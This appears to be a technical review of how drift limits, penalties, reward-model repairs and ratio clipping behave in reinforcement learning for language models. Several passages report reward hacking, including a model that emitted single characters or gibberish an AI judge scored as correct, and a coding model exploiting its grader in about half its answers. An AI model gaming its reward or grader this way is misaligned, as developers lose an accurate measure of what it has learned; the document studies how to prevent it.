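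That figure comes from Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*. Their method, Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (DRPO), multiplies SPO's cost by μ, the token's probability under the model that generated it:

rA − (|A|/2δ)μ(r − 1)²

The best point is now a fixed change in probability. If π is the token's probability under the updated model, the best π is μ + δ for a positive advantage and μ − δ for a negative one. DPPO, a hard mask developed by Qi and colleagues, has the same boundary but sets the gradient to zero beyond it. DRPO instead multiplies the gradient that the token would have without any limit by

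w = 1 − s|π − μ|/δ

where s is 1 if the token has moved in the rewarded direction and −1 if it has moved the other way. The table gives the weights for a token with a positive advantage, μ = 0.5 and δ = 0.2.

| New probability | Distance moved | Weight under a hard mask | Weight under DRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Half the boundary | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | At the boundary | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | Twice the boundary | 0 | −1 |

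At twice the boundary, DRPO pushes as hard as if there were no limit, but in the opposite direction. If the probability had instead fallen to 0.4, the weight would be 1.5, and the token would return faster than under the mask. DRPO gives a weight of 0.996 to the rare token that SPO weighted at −44.

Yao and colleagues tested DRPO on mathematics problems with four models of 1.5 to 35 billion parameters. They trained one model at three levels of numerical precision, making six settings. The baselines were GRPO, SPO, DPPO and training with no limit. On problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, DRPO matched or beat the best baseline in every setting. GRPO and SPO were often unstable, above all at low precision, where the sampling and training programs disagree more. Training with no limit sometimes worked well but lost accuracy in three of the six settings, including a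 fall from 25% to 17% with the 4-billion-parameter model.

A variant that applied the penalty only beyond DPPO's boundary did about as well as full DRPO. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from pulling tokens back once they cross the boundary, rather than from gradually weakening their gradients as they approach it.

However, Yao and colleagues give δ as 12.5. A probability can't change by more than 1, so w would always lie between 0.92 and 1.08, and the gradient would never reverse. One of their captions calls the setting a coefficient, so 12.5 may instead be the multiplier 1/(2δ). In that case, δ is 0.04 and the gradient does reverse. This reading fits the results better, because an adjustment of at most 8% would hardly rescue runs that failed without a limit. The experiments support the explanation about pulling tokens back only if this reading is correct.

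### Fading without pulling back

A limit can also be smooth without ever reversing the gradient. Alibaba's Qwen team built one, described by Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*. Their method, SAPO, multiplies each token's gradient by

w = 4p(1 − p), where p = 1/(1 + e^(−τ(r − 1)))

The weight is 1 at r = 1 and shrinks towards zero as r moves away from 1, at a rate set by the temperature τ. Gao and colleagues used a τ of 1.0 for tokens with positive advantage and 1.05 for those with negative advantage. These values are permissive, since with τ = 1 a token keeps 99% of its gradient at a ratio of 1.2, 79% at 2 and 7% at 5.

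The temperature is higher for negative advantages because making one token less likely makes many others more likely, most of which are unsuitable. When Gao and colleagues lowered this temperature to 0.95, training became much less stable.

In its main experiment, the team trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics. Training collapsed early with both GRPO and GSPO, which clips the geometric mean of the token ratios in an answer instead of each ratio separately. With SAPO, training stayed stable for longer and reached higher accuracy. The team also used SAPO to train its Qwen3-VL models, which handle images as well as text.

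On tasks that take many steps, the result was the opposite. In *ARLArena*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on household tasks in a text game, online shopping, a box-pushing puzzle and mathematics with tools. SAPO averaged 32.2 across these tasks, compared with 46.2 for GRPO and 52.3 for GSPO. On the household tasks, SAPO improved quickly at first and then collapsed around step 130.

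Wang and colleagues traced the collapse largely to answers with negative advantage that had already become less likely. SAPO hardly restrains training on these, because the ratio starts at 1 and can't fall below 0, so it never moves far enough to reduce the weight much. At a ratio of 0.5, the weight is still 0.93, while a clip at 0.8 would have removed the gradient. Dropping such answers from training altogether, which is a hard rule, raised success on the household tasks from 25% to 77%, while a stronger KL penalty raised it only to 48%. The width of SAPO's gate can't be the whole explanation, because narrowing it by raising the temperature to 2 and then 3 lowered success further.

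SAPO removes the abrupt switch but does not pull updates back towards the boundary. Its collapse is therefore evidence against the idea that smoothness alone makes training stable, but not against SPO or DRPO.

### Drift that follows the evidence

The usual graded penalty over a whole training run is the KL penalty against the reference model. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(R/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. The reference model supplies the prior probabilities, e^(R/β) is the evidence, and the trained model combines them.

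Suppose the reference model gives a good answer a probability of 1%, all other answers have equal rewards, and β is 0.5. If the good answer's reward is higher by 1, its odds increase by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its probability rises to about 7%. A difference of 0.1 raises the probability only to 1.2%, and with no difference it stays at 1%. Under a KL cap, by contrast, drift doesn't depend on the size of the difference.

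The interpretation works best when the reward comes from human comparisons. Developers usually fit a reward model so that a gap of g between two scores predicts odds of e^g to 1 that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. With β = 1, training multiplies the relative odds of the two answers by e^g. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by the tenth power of e^g, as if ten independent comparisons had given the same evidence. A gap of 1 predicts that 73% of raters prefer the higher-scoring answer, but training with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of that answer relative to the other by about 22,000.

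The argument is weak when the reward is wrong, because a large error has the same effect as strong evidence. Drift is therefore greatest for the answers that the reward model overrates most. The argument also requires the scale of the scores to be meaningful, because doubling every reward makes the evidence count twice as much.

Korbak and colleagues support the penalty mainly because, without it, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward is perfect. The model then loses its variety and any indication of how uncertain it is. That is a good reason to limit drift, but not specifically to use a graded penalty, because the best policy under a KL cap has the same exponential form as under a graded penalty.

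The framework also allows absolute rules. If a chatbot must never swear, the evidence is 0 for an answer that contains a swear word and 1 for any other. If 2% of the reference model's answers contain one, the best policy removes them and makes every other answer about 2% more likely. This moves the model only 0.02 nats from the reference model, so a strict rule about content need not cause much drift.

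Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view gives little help with choosing β and doesn't yet explain why average reward in RLHF runs rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The earlier example with normally distributed rewards suggests an explanation, because the gain there was σ√(2D).

### Penalties that start at a threshold

A rectified penalty reduces the reward only when a quantity passes a limit. Certifiable Safe RLHF uses a fixed penalty of this kind. Unlike an ordinary penalty, which needs the right coefficient, a rectified penalty only needs one that is large enough.

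In the cosine problem from the case for hard limits, no ordinary coefficient gave the right answer, x = 0.52. With a rectified penalty and the same limit of 0.5 on sin x, the quantity to minimize is

cos x + c × max(0, sin x − 0.5)

At x = 0.52, the penalty is zero and the sum is 0.87. At x = 1.57, the far end of the range, the sum is 0.5c. The sum is concave between these two points, so its lowest value there is at one of them. Any c above 1.73 therefore makes 0.52 the best choice in the whole range. Training can still miss it, though. With c = 2, a downhill search that starts above x = 1.11 ends at 1.57.

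In general, the best policy under a rectified penalty meets the constraint exactly if the coefficient λ is greater than the most reward that each unit of excess cost can add. Suppose a developer allows 1% of answers to be unsafe, and each further percentage point would add at most 0.05 to the average reward. That is at most 5 per unit, so with any λ above 5, the penalty for exceeding the limit is larger than the reward gained. Developers rarely know this rate. The theorem by Pandit and colleagues requires only the maximum reward, but it guarantees that any excess is small, not that it is zero.

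The exact match depends on the sudden change in slope at the threshold. A squared penalty, (λ/2) × excess², would be smooth, but its slope at the threshold is zero, so a small violation always gains more reward than the penalty removes. With a reward rate of 5, the best excess is 5/λ, which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero. A penalty that starts at the threshold therefore cannot be both smooth and exact. SPO and DRPO avoid this problem by starting their penalties well inside the boundary and scaling them to the advantage, which is the reward rate for a single token.

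Pandit and colleagues limited the average cost rather than the cost of each answer because they expected training against the worst case to be brittle. On 120 prompts written to get around a model's safety training, their model gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22. However, the test favoured their model because the classifier that judged the answers was their own and had also supplied the cost during training.

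### What the penalty measures

The general case for soft limits is weakened by DRPO's ablations, in which Yao and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. They replaced DRPO's penalty with KL and total-variation penalties on drift from the model that generated the data, and these did worse. An ordinary KL penalty without the factor |A| did worse than DRPO in all six settings.

Yao and colleagues attribute this to the gradients these penalties produce on sampled tokens. Their KL penalty balances the reward at a fixed ratio, if at all, so it again treats rare and common tokens very differently. Their total-variation penalty changes the gradient by the same amount whether a token has moved slightly or a long way. DRPO's boundary is also based on total variation, so the choice of divergence is a weak predictor of how a penalty will behave in training.

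One of these comparisons is weak evidence against KL penalties. Yao and colleagues multiplied the usual KL estimate by |A|, and the resulting penalty changed the gradient even at a ratio of 1, where the model has not moved and a true KL divergence has zero slope. But they also tried a version without this flaw on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and it did worse than DRPO at every penalty strength they tested. These results don't directly address Korbak and colleagues' argument, which concerns drift from the reference model over a whole run.

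Removing |A| from SPO and DRPO also made training less stable. Without it, DRPO's best change in probability is A × δ instead of δ. An advantage of 1.73, like that of the right answer in the arithmetic example, would then move the boundary out by 73%, so higher rewards could again allow more drift.

The main comparison also suggests that the quantity measured matters more than whether the limit is hard or soft. GRPO limits the ratio with a clip and SPO limits it with a smooth penalty, and both were often unstable. DPPO, which uses a hard mask on the change in probability, trained the 30-billion-parameter model stably at normal precision, though more slowly than DRPO and to a lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues' results also support this, because GSPO and GRPO both use hard clips, but GSPO scored six points higher by measuring the ratio over the whole answer.

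With a well-chosen threshold, the hard mask came close to DRPO even at the lowest precision. But the best threshold there was 0.6, compared with 0.15 for the same model at normal precision. DRPO used one setting throughout, so its clearest advantage over a good hard limit may be that it needs less tuning.

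## The case for fixing the objective instead

Caps and penalties both leave the proxy reward unchanged. If that reward ranks a bad answer above a good one, training will favour the bad answer as far as the limit allows. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) therefore call KL control a "last-resort hedge". It limits the damage from a wrong reward, but they argue that correcting the reward is the more direct remedy.

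The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty supports their argument. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses it to compare the probabilities of two outputs, x and y:

p(x)/p(y) = (ref(x)/ref(y)) × e^((R(x) − R(y))/β)

Here ref is the probability under the reference model. Suppose two answers are equally likely under that model, and the proxy reward is 2 for the worse answer and 1 for the better one. With β = 0.5, the worse answer becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the better one. Raising β to 5 reduces the factor to about 1.2, but no value of β makes the better answer more likely than the worse one. The best policy under a KL cap has the same form, so a cap can't do this either.

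### Where the errors are

A limit on drift works best when the reward is accurate near the reference model and wrong only far from it. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, illustrates this with a model that has five possible answers. Their reference probabilities are 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%, and their true utilities are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. One proxy reward overrates the two rarest answers, with scores of 0.92 and 1. Another gives the commonest answer, which is worthless, a score of 0.9. Applying the exponential formula to Wahi's numbers gives these results:

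| KL penalty β | Drift, rare answers overrated | True utility | Drift, common answer overrated | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 nats | 0.31 | 0 nats | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.06 nats | 0.41 | 0.02 nats | 0.28 |
| 0.17 | 1.15 nats | 0.67 | 0.27 nats | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 2.66 nats | 0.40 | 0.47 nats | 0.09 |

A moderate penalty more than doubles the true utility with the first proxy, and a weak one loses most of that gain. Any amount of training on the second proxy does harm. A cap of 1.15 nats suits the first proxy but would let a model trained on the second give the worthless answer every time, because that takes only ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

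Wahi also gives a guarantee that holds wherever the errors occur. If the difference between proxy reward and true utility always lies within a range of width M, a drift of D nats can change the average difference by at most M√(D/2). With M = 1, a drift of 0.02 nats can change it by at most 0.1. The bound uses Pinsker's inequality, so it too is uninformative at 2 nats or more. It also requires a finite M, so it does not cover heavy-tailed reward errors.

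Wahi stresses that such guarantees cover only the quantity a developer controls. For example, limiting the number of edits to a chatbot's instructions does not limit the change in its behaviour. In one production system, an AI judge accepted 23.1% of explanations before a prompt revision and 80.0% after it, because the new prompt adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change. A KL limit does control behaviour, but inferring limited harm from limited drift still requires an assumption about the reward.

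### Training without a KL term

Developers have acted on this view mainly where a program can check the answer. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training models that write out long chains of reasoning, drops the KL penalty on the grounds that such models have to move far from their starting point anyway. That explains why the penalty gets in the way, but not why removing it is safe. The safety argument depends on the reward. *DAPO* avoids a learned reward model because training tends to exploit one, and instead gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the correct one and −1 otherwise.

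Hu and colleagues (2025) also improved reasoning with ordinary PPO, rule-based rewards and no KL term, according to Wang, Liu and Blanchet. The GLM-5 and Kimi models that Lambert describes followed in 2026. However, *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a small KL coefficient of 0.001 on tasks with checkable answers. Its main experiments on other tasks have no KL term, although their reward is the likelihood of a reference answer.

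A rough calculation shows that in this kind of training, a penalty has little effect on familiar problems but can prevent a model from learning hard ones. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The trained model would then solve a problem 99.96% of the time if the reference model solves it 10% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if the reference model solves it once in a million attempts.

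Even with a perfect checker, dropping the KL penalty can make a model lose its variety, as Korbak and colleagues warn, because repeating one correct solution every time earns full reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, as the penalty's weight β shrinks, the best policy approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers. This policy is closer to the reference model than any other policy that is always correct, so it keeps the most of that model's variety.

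Users also want more than a correct answer. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with solution checkers, such as test cases for programs. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), the company later added stages of training on examples and preferences to improve the model's language.

The type of checker also affects whether training stays stable. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares rule-based checkers for mathematics with language models that judge whether an answer is correct. Training with the rule-based checker stayed stable, but with a judge trained for this task, the reward diverged sharply from GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers after about 450 training iterations. The model in training had begun to output a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of meaningless text, and the judge accepted these as correct.

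### A pessimistic reward model

Many tasks have no reliable checker, so developers have to improve the learned reward model instead. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, lower its scores for answers that it may be overrating. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and repeats two steps:

1. Sample a group of answers, 64 in the main setting, and select the one with the highest score.
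2. Adjust the reward model to lower that answer's score relative to an answer from the reference model, while still fitting the human comparisons in the training data.

High scores fall unless the comparisons support them. Supported scores tend to stay high because lowering them would make the reward model worse at predicting the comparisons.

Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with 1 billion parameters. A larger language model judged how often the models' summaries were better than ones written by people.

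| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward ruined the summaries, while training on the pessimistic reward did not. A model can therefore drift very far without harm if its reward is sound. But the pessimistic reward without a penalty was only 0.6 percentage points better than the ordinary reward with one. PET had a clearer advantage in a second test, writing positive film reviews, where the true reward was known. It scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary training with a KL penalty.

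PET's theorem assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward, and it compares the result only with policies whose answers the human comparisons cover well. Pessimism of this kind also restricts drift, but the restriction is based on the data behind the reward instead of distance from the reference model.

### Filtering out irrelevant features

Reward models often learn to favour features such as length that raters don't value in themselves. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to prevent this with a reward model called InfoRM. It converts each answer into a list of numbers with random noise added, and computes the reward from that list alone. Training maximizes

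log-probability of the raters' choices − c × KL(encoding ‖ standard normal distribution)

where c is a fixed weight. The second term is a charge for the information that the encoding carries about the answer, so a feature survives only if it helps enough in predicting the raters' choices. Length could still survive if raters in the training data usually chose longer answers.

Miao and colleagues used InfoRM without a KL penalty to train four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared their answers with those of models trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. The table gives the win and loss percentages, and the rest were ties.

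| Model | Helpfulness prompts, InfoRM | Harmlessness prompts, InfoRM | Harmlessness prompts, InfoRM with IBL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64.4 / 9.9 | 34.9 / 28.4 | 42.8 / 16.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.5 / 9.1 | 37.6 / 32.9 | 45.2 / 20.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.1 / 12.1 | 25.1 / 27.3 | 42.1 / 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.1 / 14.7 | 29.7 / 37.8 | 33.9 / 27.1 |

InfoRM won easily on helpfulness. On harmlessness prompts, where training exploited the reward more, it lost to the KL penalty with two of the four models. The last column adds IBL, which penalizes answers whose encodings are far from those of the starting model's answers. InfoRM plus IBL won with all four models.

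The repaired reward still needed a limit on drift, but a KL penalty was not the best choice. On helpfulness prompts with Llama 2, InfoRM with IBL beat InfoRM with a KL penalty by 57% to 13%. IBL lets a model change its wording as long as the features relevant to raters stay within the usual range.

### Hedging between close answers

Wang, Liu and Blanchet assume that the errors in the reward model's scores for a prompt add up to at most δ. Without retraining the reward model, they choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall compared with the best policy for the true scores.

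Suppose three answers have scores of 2, 1.5 and 0. With δ = 1, the best policy gives them probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%. With δ = 4, the probabilities are 54%, 42% and 4%. The policy spreads probability to answers that score nearly as well as the best one, instead of to whatever the reference model usually writes, as it would under a KL penalty.

In practice, their method adds a bonus to the reward of every sampled answer in GRPO and has no KL penalty. They tested it on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, using a second reward model that played no part in training as a proxy for true utility. The best improvement during training was 1.43 with their method, 1.27 with unmodified GRPO and 1.20 with PPO. InfoRM reached only 0.87, so its advantage in Miao and colleagues' tests did not carry over here.

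None of these runs had a KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether repairing the reward works better than limiting drift. The comparison also uses each method's peak performance, which amounts to stopping training at the ideal distance from the starting model. Wang, Liu and Blanchet acknowledge that all the methods can get worse if training continues too far. Their own method uses KL divergence from the reference model to decide how large an error to allow for.

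### The case for keeping a limit

The main reply to this view is that nobody can show a reward is free of errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) separates mistakes in applying a criterion from faults in the criterion itself, and notes that a better judge fixes only the former. Even a flawless test of final answers rewards a lucky guess backed by invented reasoning. Developers can correct the faults they know about, but Wahi's bound on the effect of drift requires knowing only how large the errors could be, not where they are.

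Exploits are common even when a program assigns the reward. In a coding experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a limit exploited the grader in 49.8% of its answers. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the exploits, but accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model's, which supports the complaint that such penalties block useful learning. Another penalty, PPR, suppressed the exploits and kept the accuracy gains. PPR also uses a KL divergence, but measures it against what the initial model would write in its default persona. The reward was the same in every run, so in this case a better limit was enough to suppress the exploits without changing the objective.

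Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also leave the reward unchanged. They penalize large gradients, which steers training towards policies where small changes to the weights have little effect. They found that reward models tend to be more accurate for such policies. Their method did better than a KL penalty in RLHF and in mathematics with either rule-based rewards or an AI judge.

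Developers can also combine a repaired reward with a limit. *IR³* (2026) estimates which part of a model's learned reward comes from exploits. One version trains on the rest with a KL penalty, while another uses a Lagrange multiplier to cap the average reward from exploits. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wang, Tian and colleagues recommend combining limits on drift with changes to the reward, such as bounding it. They argue that limiting drift does not make a bad reward reliable, and that a reshaped reward still fails under unlimited optimization.

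A pessimistic reward and a KL penalty need tuning together. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, adding the penalty to the reward lowered the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%. The reward already discouraged answers that the data did not support, and the penalty also excluded good answers.

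## Does ratio clipping keep a model close to its last version?

Even with a flawless reward, developers would have one reason to limit updates, because a model learns from answers that a slightly older version of it wrote. PPO and GRPO rely on ratio clipping to keep the two versions close. Clipping usually slows the drift between them but does not cap it, and the theorem that motivates clipping guarantees almost nothing for answers of ordinary length.

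### The trust-region guarantee

Before an update, a training program has no answers from the model it is about to produce. It estimates the improvement by reweighting the old model's answers. This estimate is the surrogate gain, which Qi and colleagues define for language models as the average, over the old model's answers, of

R × Σ(rₜ − 1)

where R is the answer's reward and rₜ is the probability ratio of its t-th token. The estimate treats each token's change separately. In fact, a change to an early token also alters the text that every later token continues, and the surrogate gain leaves this out.

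The trust-region theorem limits the resulting error. Its classical form, which comes from the work on TRPO, assumes that later rewards count for less by a factor γ at each step, and its error term contains a division by (1−γ)². A language model usually earns a single undiscounted reward at the end of its answer, so γ is 1 and the formula breaks down. Qi and colleagues prove a version for answers of up to T tokens:

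improvement ≥ surrogate gain − 2ξT(T−1)D²

Here ξ is the largest absolute reward, and D is the largest total variation between the old and new next-token distributions in any context.

Suppose T is 1,000, D is 0.001 and rewards go up to 1. The error term is then 2 × 1,000 × 999 × 0.000001, or about 2. The surrogate gain is at most 2ξTD, which is also 2, so the theorem guarantees almost no improvement even in the best case. It can guarantee an improvement only if D is below 1/(T−1), and developers use far looser limits. At D = 0.15, a typical threshold for Qi and colleagues' own method, the error term is about 45,000.

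They also prove a version in which the error term is 4ξ times the expected sum of the total variation over an answer's tokens, which grows more slowly with the answer's length. The surrogate gain is at most 2ξ times the same sum, so this version can limit how much worse the model gets but cannot guarantee that it improves.

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives tighter bounds. In its example, an answer has 4,096 tokens, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the KL divergence is at most 0.0001 nats in any context. The error term falls from 1,677 in the classical bound to 8.2, or to 4.1 with a further assumption about total variation. Even 4.1 is too large to distinguish a gain from a loss, though the paper calls the result non-vacuous. The same example assumes a total variation of 0.05 between the two models' whole answers, which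 alone limits any change in average reward to 0.05.

The theorem does explain why smaller updates are safer. Its error term shrinks with the square of the drift, while the surrogate gain shrinks only in proportion to it, so the estimate is reliable for small enough steps. At the step sizes used in practice, evidence for any limit has to come from experiments.

### What clipping leaves open

The theorem requires a limit on how much the whole next-token distribution changes in every context, but clipping only determines whether a sampled token contributes to the next gradient step.

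In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) found that the largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost every standard reinforcement learning task they tested, despite an upper limit of 1.2. They also proved that a small step will move a clipped ratio further outside the limits if the combined gradient of the other samples pushes it in that direction. This condition held for 25% to 45% of the samples, depending on the task. Momentum, which carries part of earlier gradients into later steps, can have the same effect. The clip also acts on the ratio before each step, so the ratios are not checked after the last step of a batch.

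Wang, He and colleagues still say that clipping has an important restraining effect. Their fix was to reverse the gradient outside the trust region, which the graded penalties described earlier also do.

A second problem is that the model can move far from its last version even if every sampled ratio stays within the limits. Suppose the model can choose among three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and it samples the first. An update could leave that token at 0.5 while moving nearly all of the second token's probability to the third. The sampled token's ratio would be 1, but the total variation between the old and new distributions would be almost 0.3. The KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one grows without limit as the second token's probability approaches zero. Wang, He and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever there are at least three options.

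The ratio is also a poor measure of how much the sampled token's probability has changed. In an example from Qi and colleagues, one token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, a ratio of 100, while another's falls from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of about 0.81, even though the second change is much larger in absolute terms.

| Change in probability | Ratio | Probability moved | Clip at 0.8 and 1.2 | Limit of 0.15 on probability moved |
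|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | Blocks a further rise | Allows a further rise |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | Allows a further fall | Blocks a further fall |

The clip stops the smaller change and lets the larger one continue, although the larger one moves 19 times as much probability. A token whose probability starts above 0.83 can't reach a ratio of 1.2, so the upper limit doesn't restrict it.

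Finally, clipping has no upper limit for tokens with negative advantage. Their gradient grows in proportion to the ratio, so at a ratio of 3 it is three times as strong as at a ratio of 1. This is useful if a bad token really has become three times as likely, but it does damage if the ratio is high because of a numerical error.

*QaRL* (2026) describes such a case in quantized models, which store their weights with fewer digits to save time and memory. Some of these models produce clusters of repetitive or garbled tokens in long answers. These tokens are rare, so their ratios are unstable, and those with high ratios can dominate the gradient. The training package verl adds a limit at a ratio of 3 for tokens with negative advantage.

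### Disagreement before any learning

Numerical errors of this kind are common because two different programs usually run the model. An inference engine generates the answers quickly, and a training engine then recomputes their probabilities to obtain gradients. The two engines can compute different probabilities even with identical weights. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) lists causes including the precision of the numbers, where each program rounds them, and the order of additions. Computer arithmetic rounds after each operation, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c).

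These differences can change which token is most likely, as *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts, and a tiny difference can change which experts are used.

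The disagreement between the two engines uses up part of the clipping range before the weights change. Suppose the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.001, while the training engine computes 0.00125 from the same weights. The ratio starts at 1.25, already above an upper limit of 1.2, so a positive advantage has no effect on the token. If the training engine computes 0.0008 instead, the token's probability can rise by half before the clip applies.

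Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured this error at about 0.02 nats per token when the inference engine used 8-bit numbers and below 0.001 nats with the more usual 16-bit numbers. Over a long answer, the 8-bit errors added up to 8.9 nats. An upper limit of 1.2 on the ratio corresponds to 0.18 nats, so the 8-bit error per token is about a ninth of the allowance. The share is much larger for rare tokens. Qi and colleagues found that the ratios of these tokens were highly volatile even though the probabilities barely differed.

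When training takes only one gradient step per batch, the clip may respond only to noise from the mismatch between the engine that generates samples and the engine that trains the model. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) reports runs of this type, in which the ratio differed from 1 only because the two engines assigned different probabilities to the same tokens.

Noise from 8-bit training can cause clipping to remove useful gradients. In *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), garbled answers mostly had negative advantages, and the noise pushed more of their tokens below the lower limit. Clipping therefore removed gradients that would have discouraged garbled text. The paper proposes moving the lower limit until it clips the same share of negative-advantage tokens as in 16-bit training, then rebalancing the updates for positive and negative advantages.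 This may restore the balance of training, but because the limit then depends on the noise, it is no longer a fixed bound on how far a token's probability may move.

### Close to which version?

Many training programs keep numerical noise out of the ratio by recomputing the old probabilities with the training engine before they start on a batch. All ratios then begin at 1. But the clip is then based only on change from the recomputed probabilities, so the gap between those and the probabilities used to generate the answers can grow unchecked.

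Qi and colleagues tested this choice on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their method was stable when it measured change from the inference engine's probabilities. When they switched to recomputed probabilities and changed nothing else, the mismatch grew and performance collapsed.

Li, Zhou and Lan found a similar problem when the inference engine's weights are out of date. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on arithmetic puzzles for 40 rounds. In one setting, the inference engine kept its initial weights throughout, and in another it had current weights but used 8-bit numbers. They ran PPO with and without the clip, and calculated the clipped ratio relative to the training engine's model at the start of each batch. They measured drift as the KL divergence from a normally trained model, divided by the divergence between two normal runs.

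| Setting | Method | Final drift | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mismatch | Normal training | 1 | 46.5% |
| 8-bit inference | PPO without the clip | 336 | 0% |
| 8-bit inference | PPO with the clip | 14 | 26.2% |
| Outdated weights | PPO without the clip | 534 | 0% |
| Outdated weights | PPO with the clip | 699 | 0% |

The clip helped a great deal with 8-bit inference, where taking four gradient steps on each batch caused the extra damage. It did not help with outdated weights, because it measured change only from the start of each batch, while the model being trained kept moving further from the one that wrote the answers.

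The paper's own method, DLC, clips the ratio between the current model's probabilities and those from the inference engine's older weights. The training engine computes both, and DLC corrects for numerical error separately. With outdated weights, its final drift was 1.9 and it solved 31.7% of the puzzles. Another method, which doesn't use PPO's clip, weights each token by a truncated ratio and applies a similar correction. It did about as well, with a drift of 2.1 and 32.0% of the puzzles solved, so DLC's success is weak evidence that the clip itself helps.

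DLC also copies the current weights to the inference engine when the effective sample size falls below one half, which it treats as a sign that the old answers have become too unrepresentative. The effective sample size is 1 divided by the average squared ratio. It is 1 if every ratio is 1, and one half if half of the tokens have a ratio of 2 and the rest have a ratio near 0. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, copying the weights this way prevented collapses that occurred with the clip alone. It keeps the two versions close by updating the one that writes the answers, without restricting the one being trained.

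Even with these corrections, training adjusts the weights to work well in the training engine, while users receive answers from the inference engine. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) argues for removing the mismatch at its source by using FP16, which rounds more finely than BF16, the usual 16-bit format.

### Measuring the distribution instead of the ratio

DPPO, the hard mask from Qi and colleagues, removes a token's gradient if the next-token distribution has moved by more than a threshold and the update would push the token's ratio further from 1.

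Comparing the probabilities of all 100,000 or more possible tokens at every position would take too much memory. The simplest version of DPPO uses only the change in the sampled token's probability, as in the last column of the table above. This change is never more than the true total variation, but it can be much less. In the three-token example, it would be 0. Another version compares the 20 most likely tokens and would detect the shift in that example. The two versions trained about equally well, so large shifts among unsampled tokens may be uncommon.

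To test whether training needs any limit, Qi and colleagues used 1,460 mathematics problems that their starting model could already solve at least sometimes. A sound method should approach 100% accuracy on these. Training without a limit eventually collapsed, even with the very small steps usual for language models, while DPPO came close to a perfect score.

They then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent the collapse. Blocking updates that further lowered the probability of a token from a poorly scoring answer, once that probability had fallen by 0.5, was enough. These made up at most 0.5% of updates. Waiting until the probability had fallen by 0.8 did not work. Qi and colleagues suggest that strongly discouraging a token the model considers likely can damage what it already knows.

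This result supports having a limit, but it is not a strong argument against clipping. If a probability falls by 0.5, the ratio is always 0.5 or lower, so an ordinary clip measured from the inference engine's probabilities would block the same updates.

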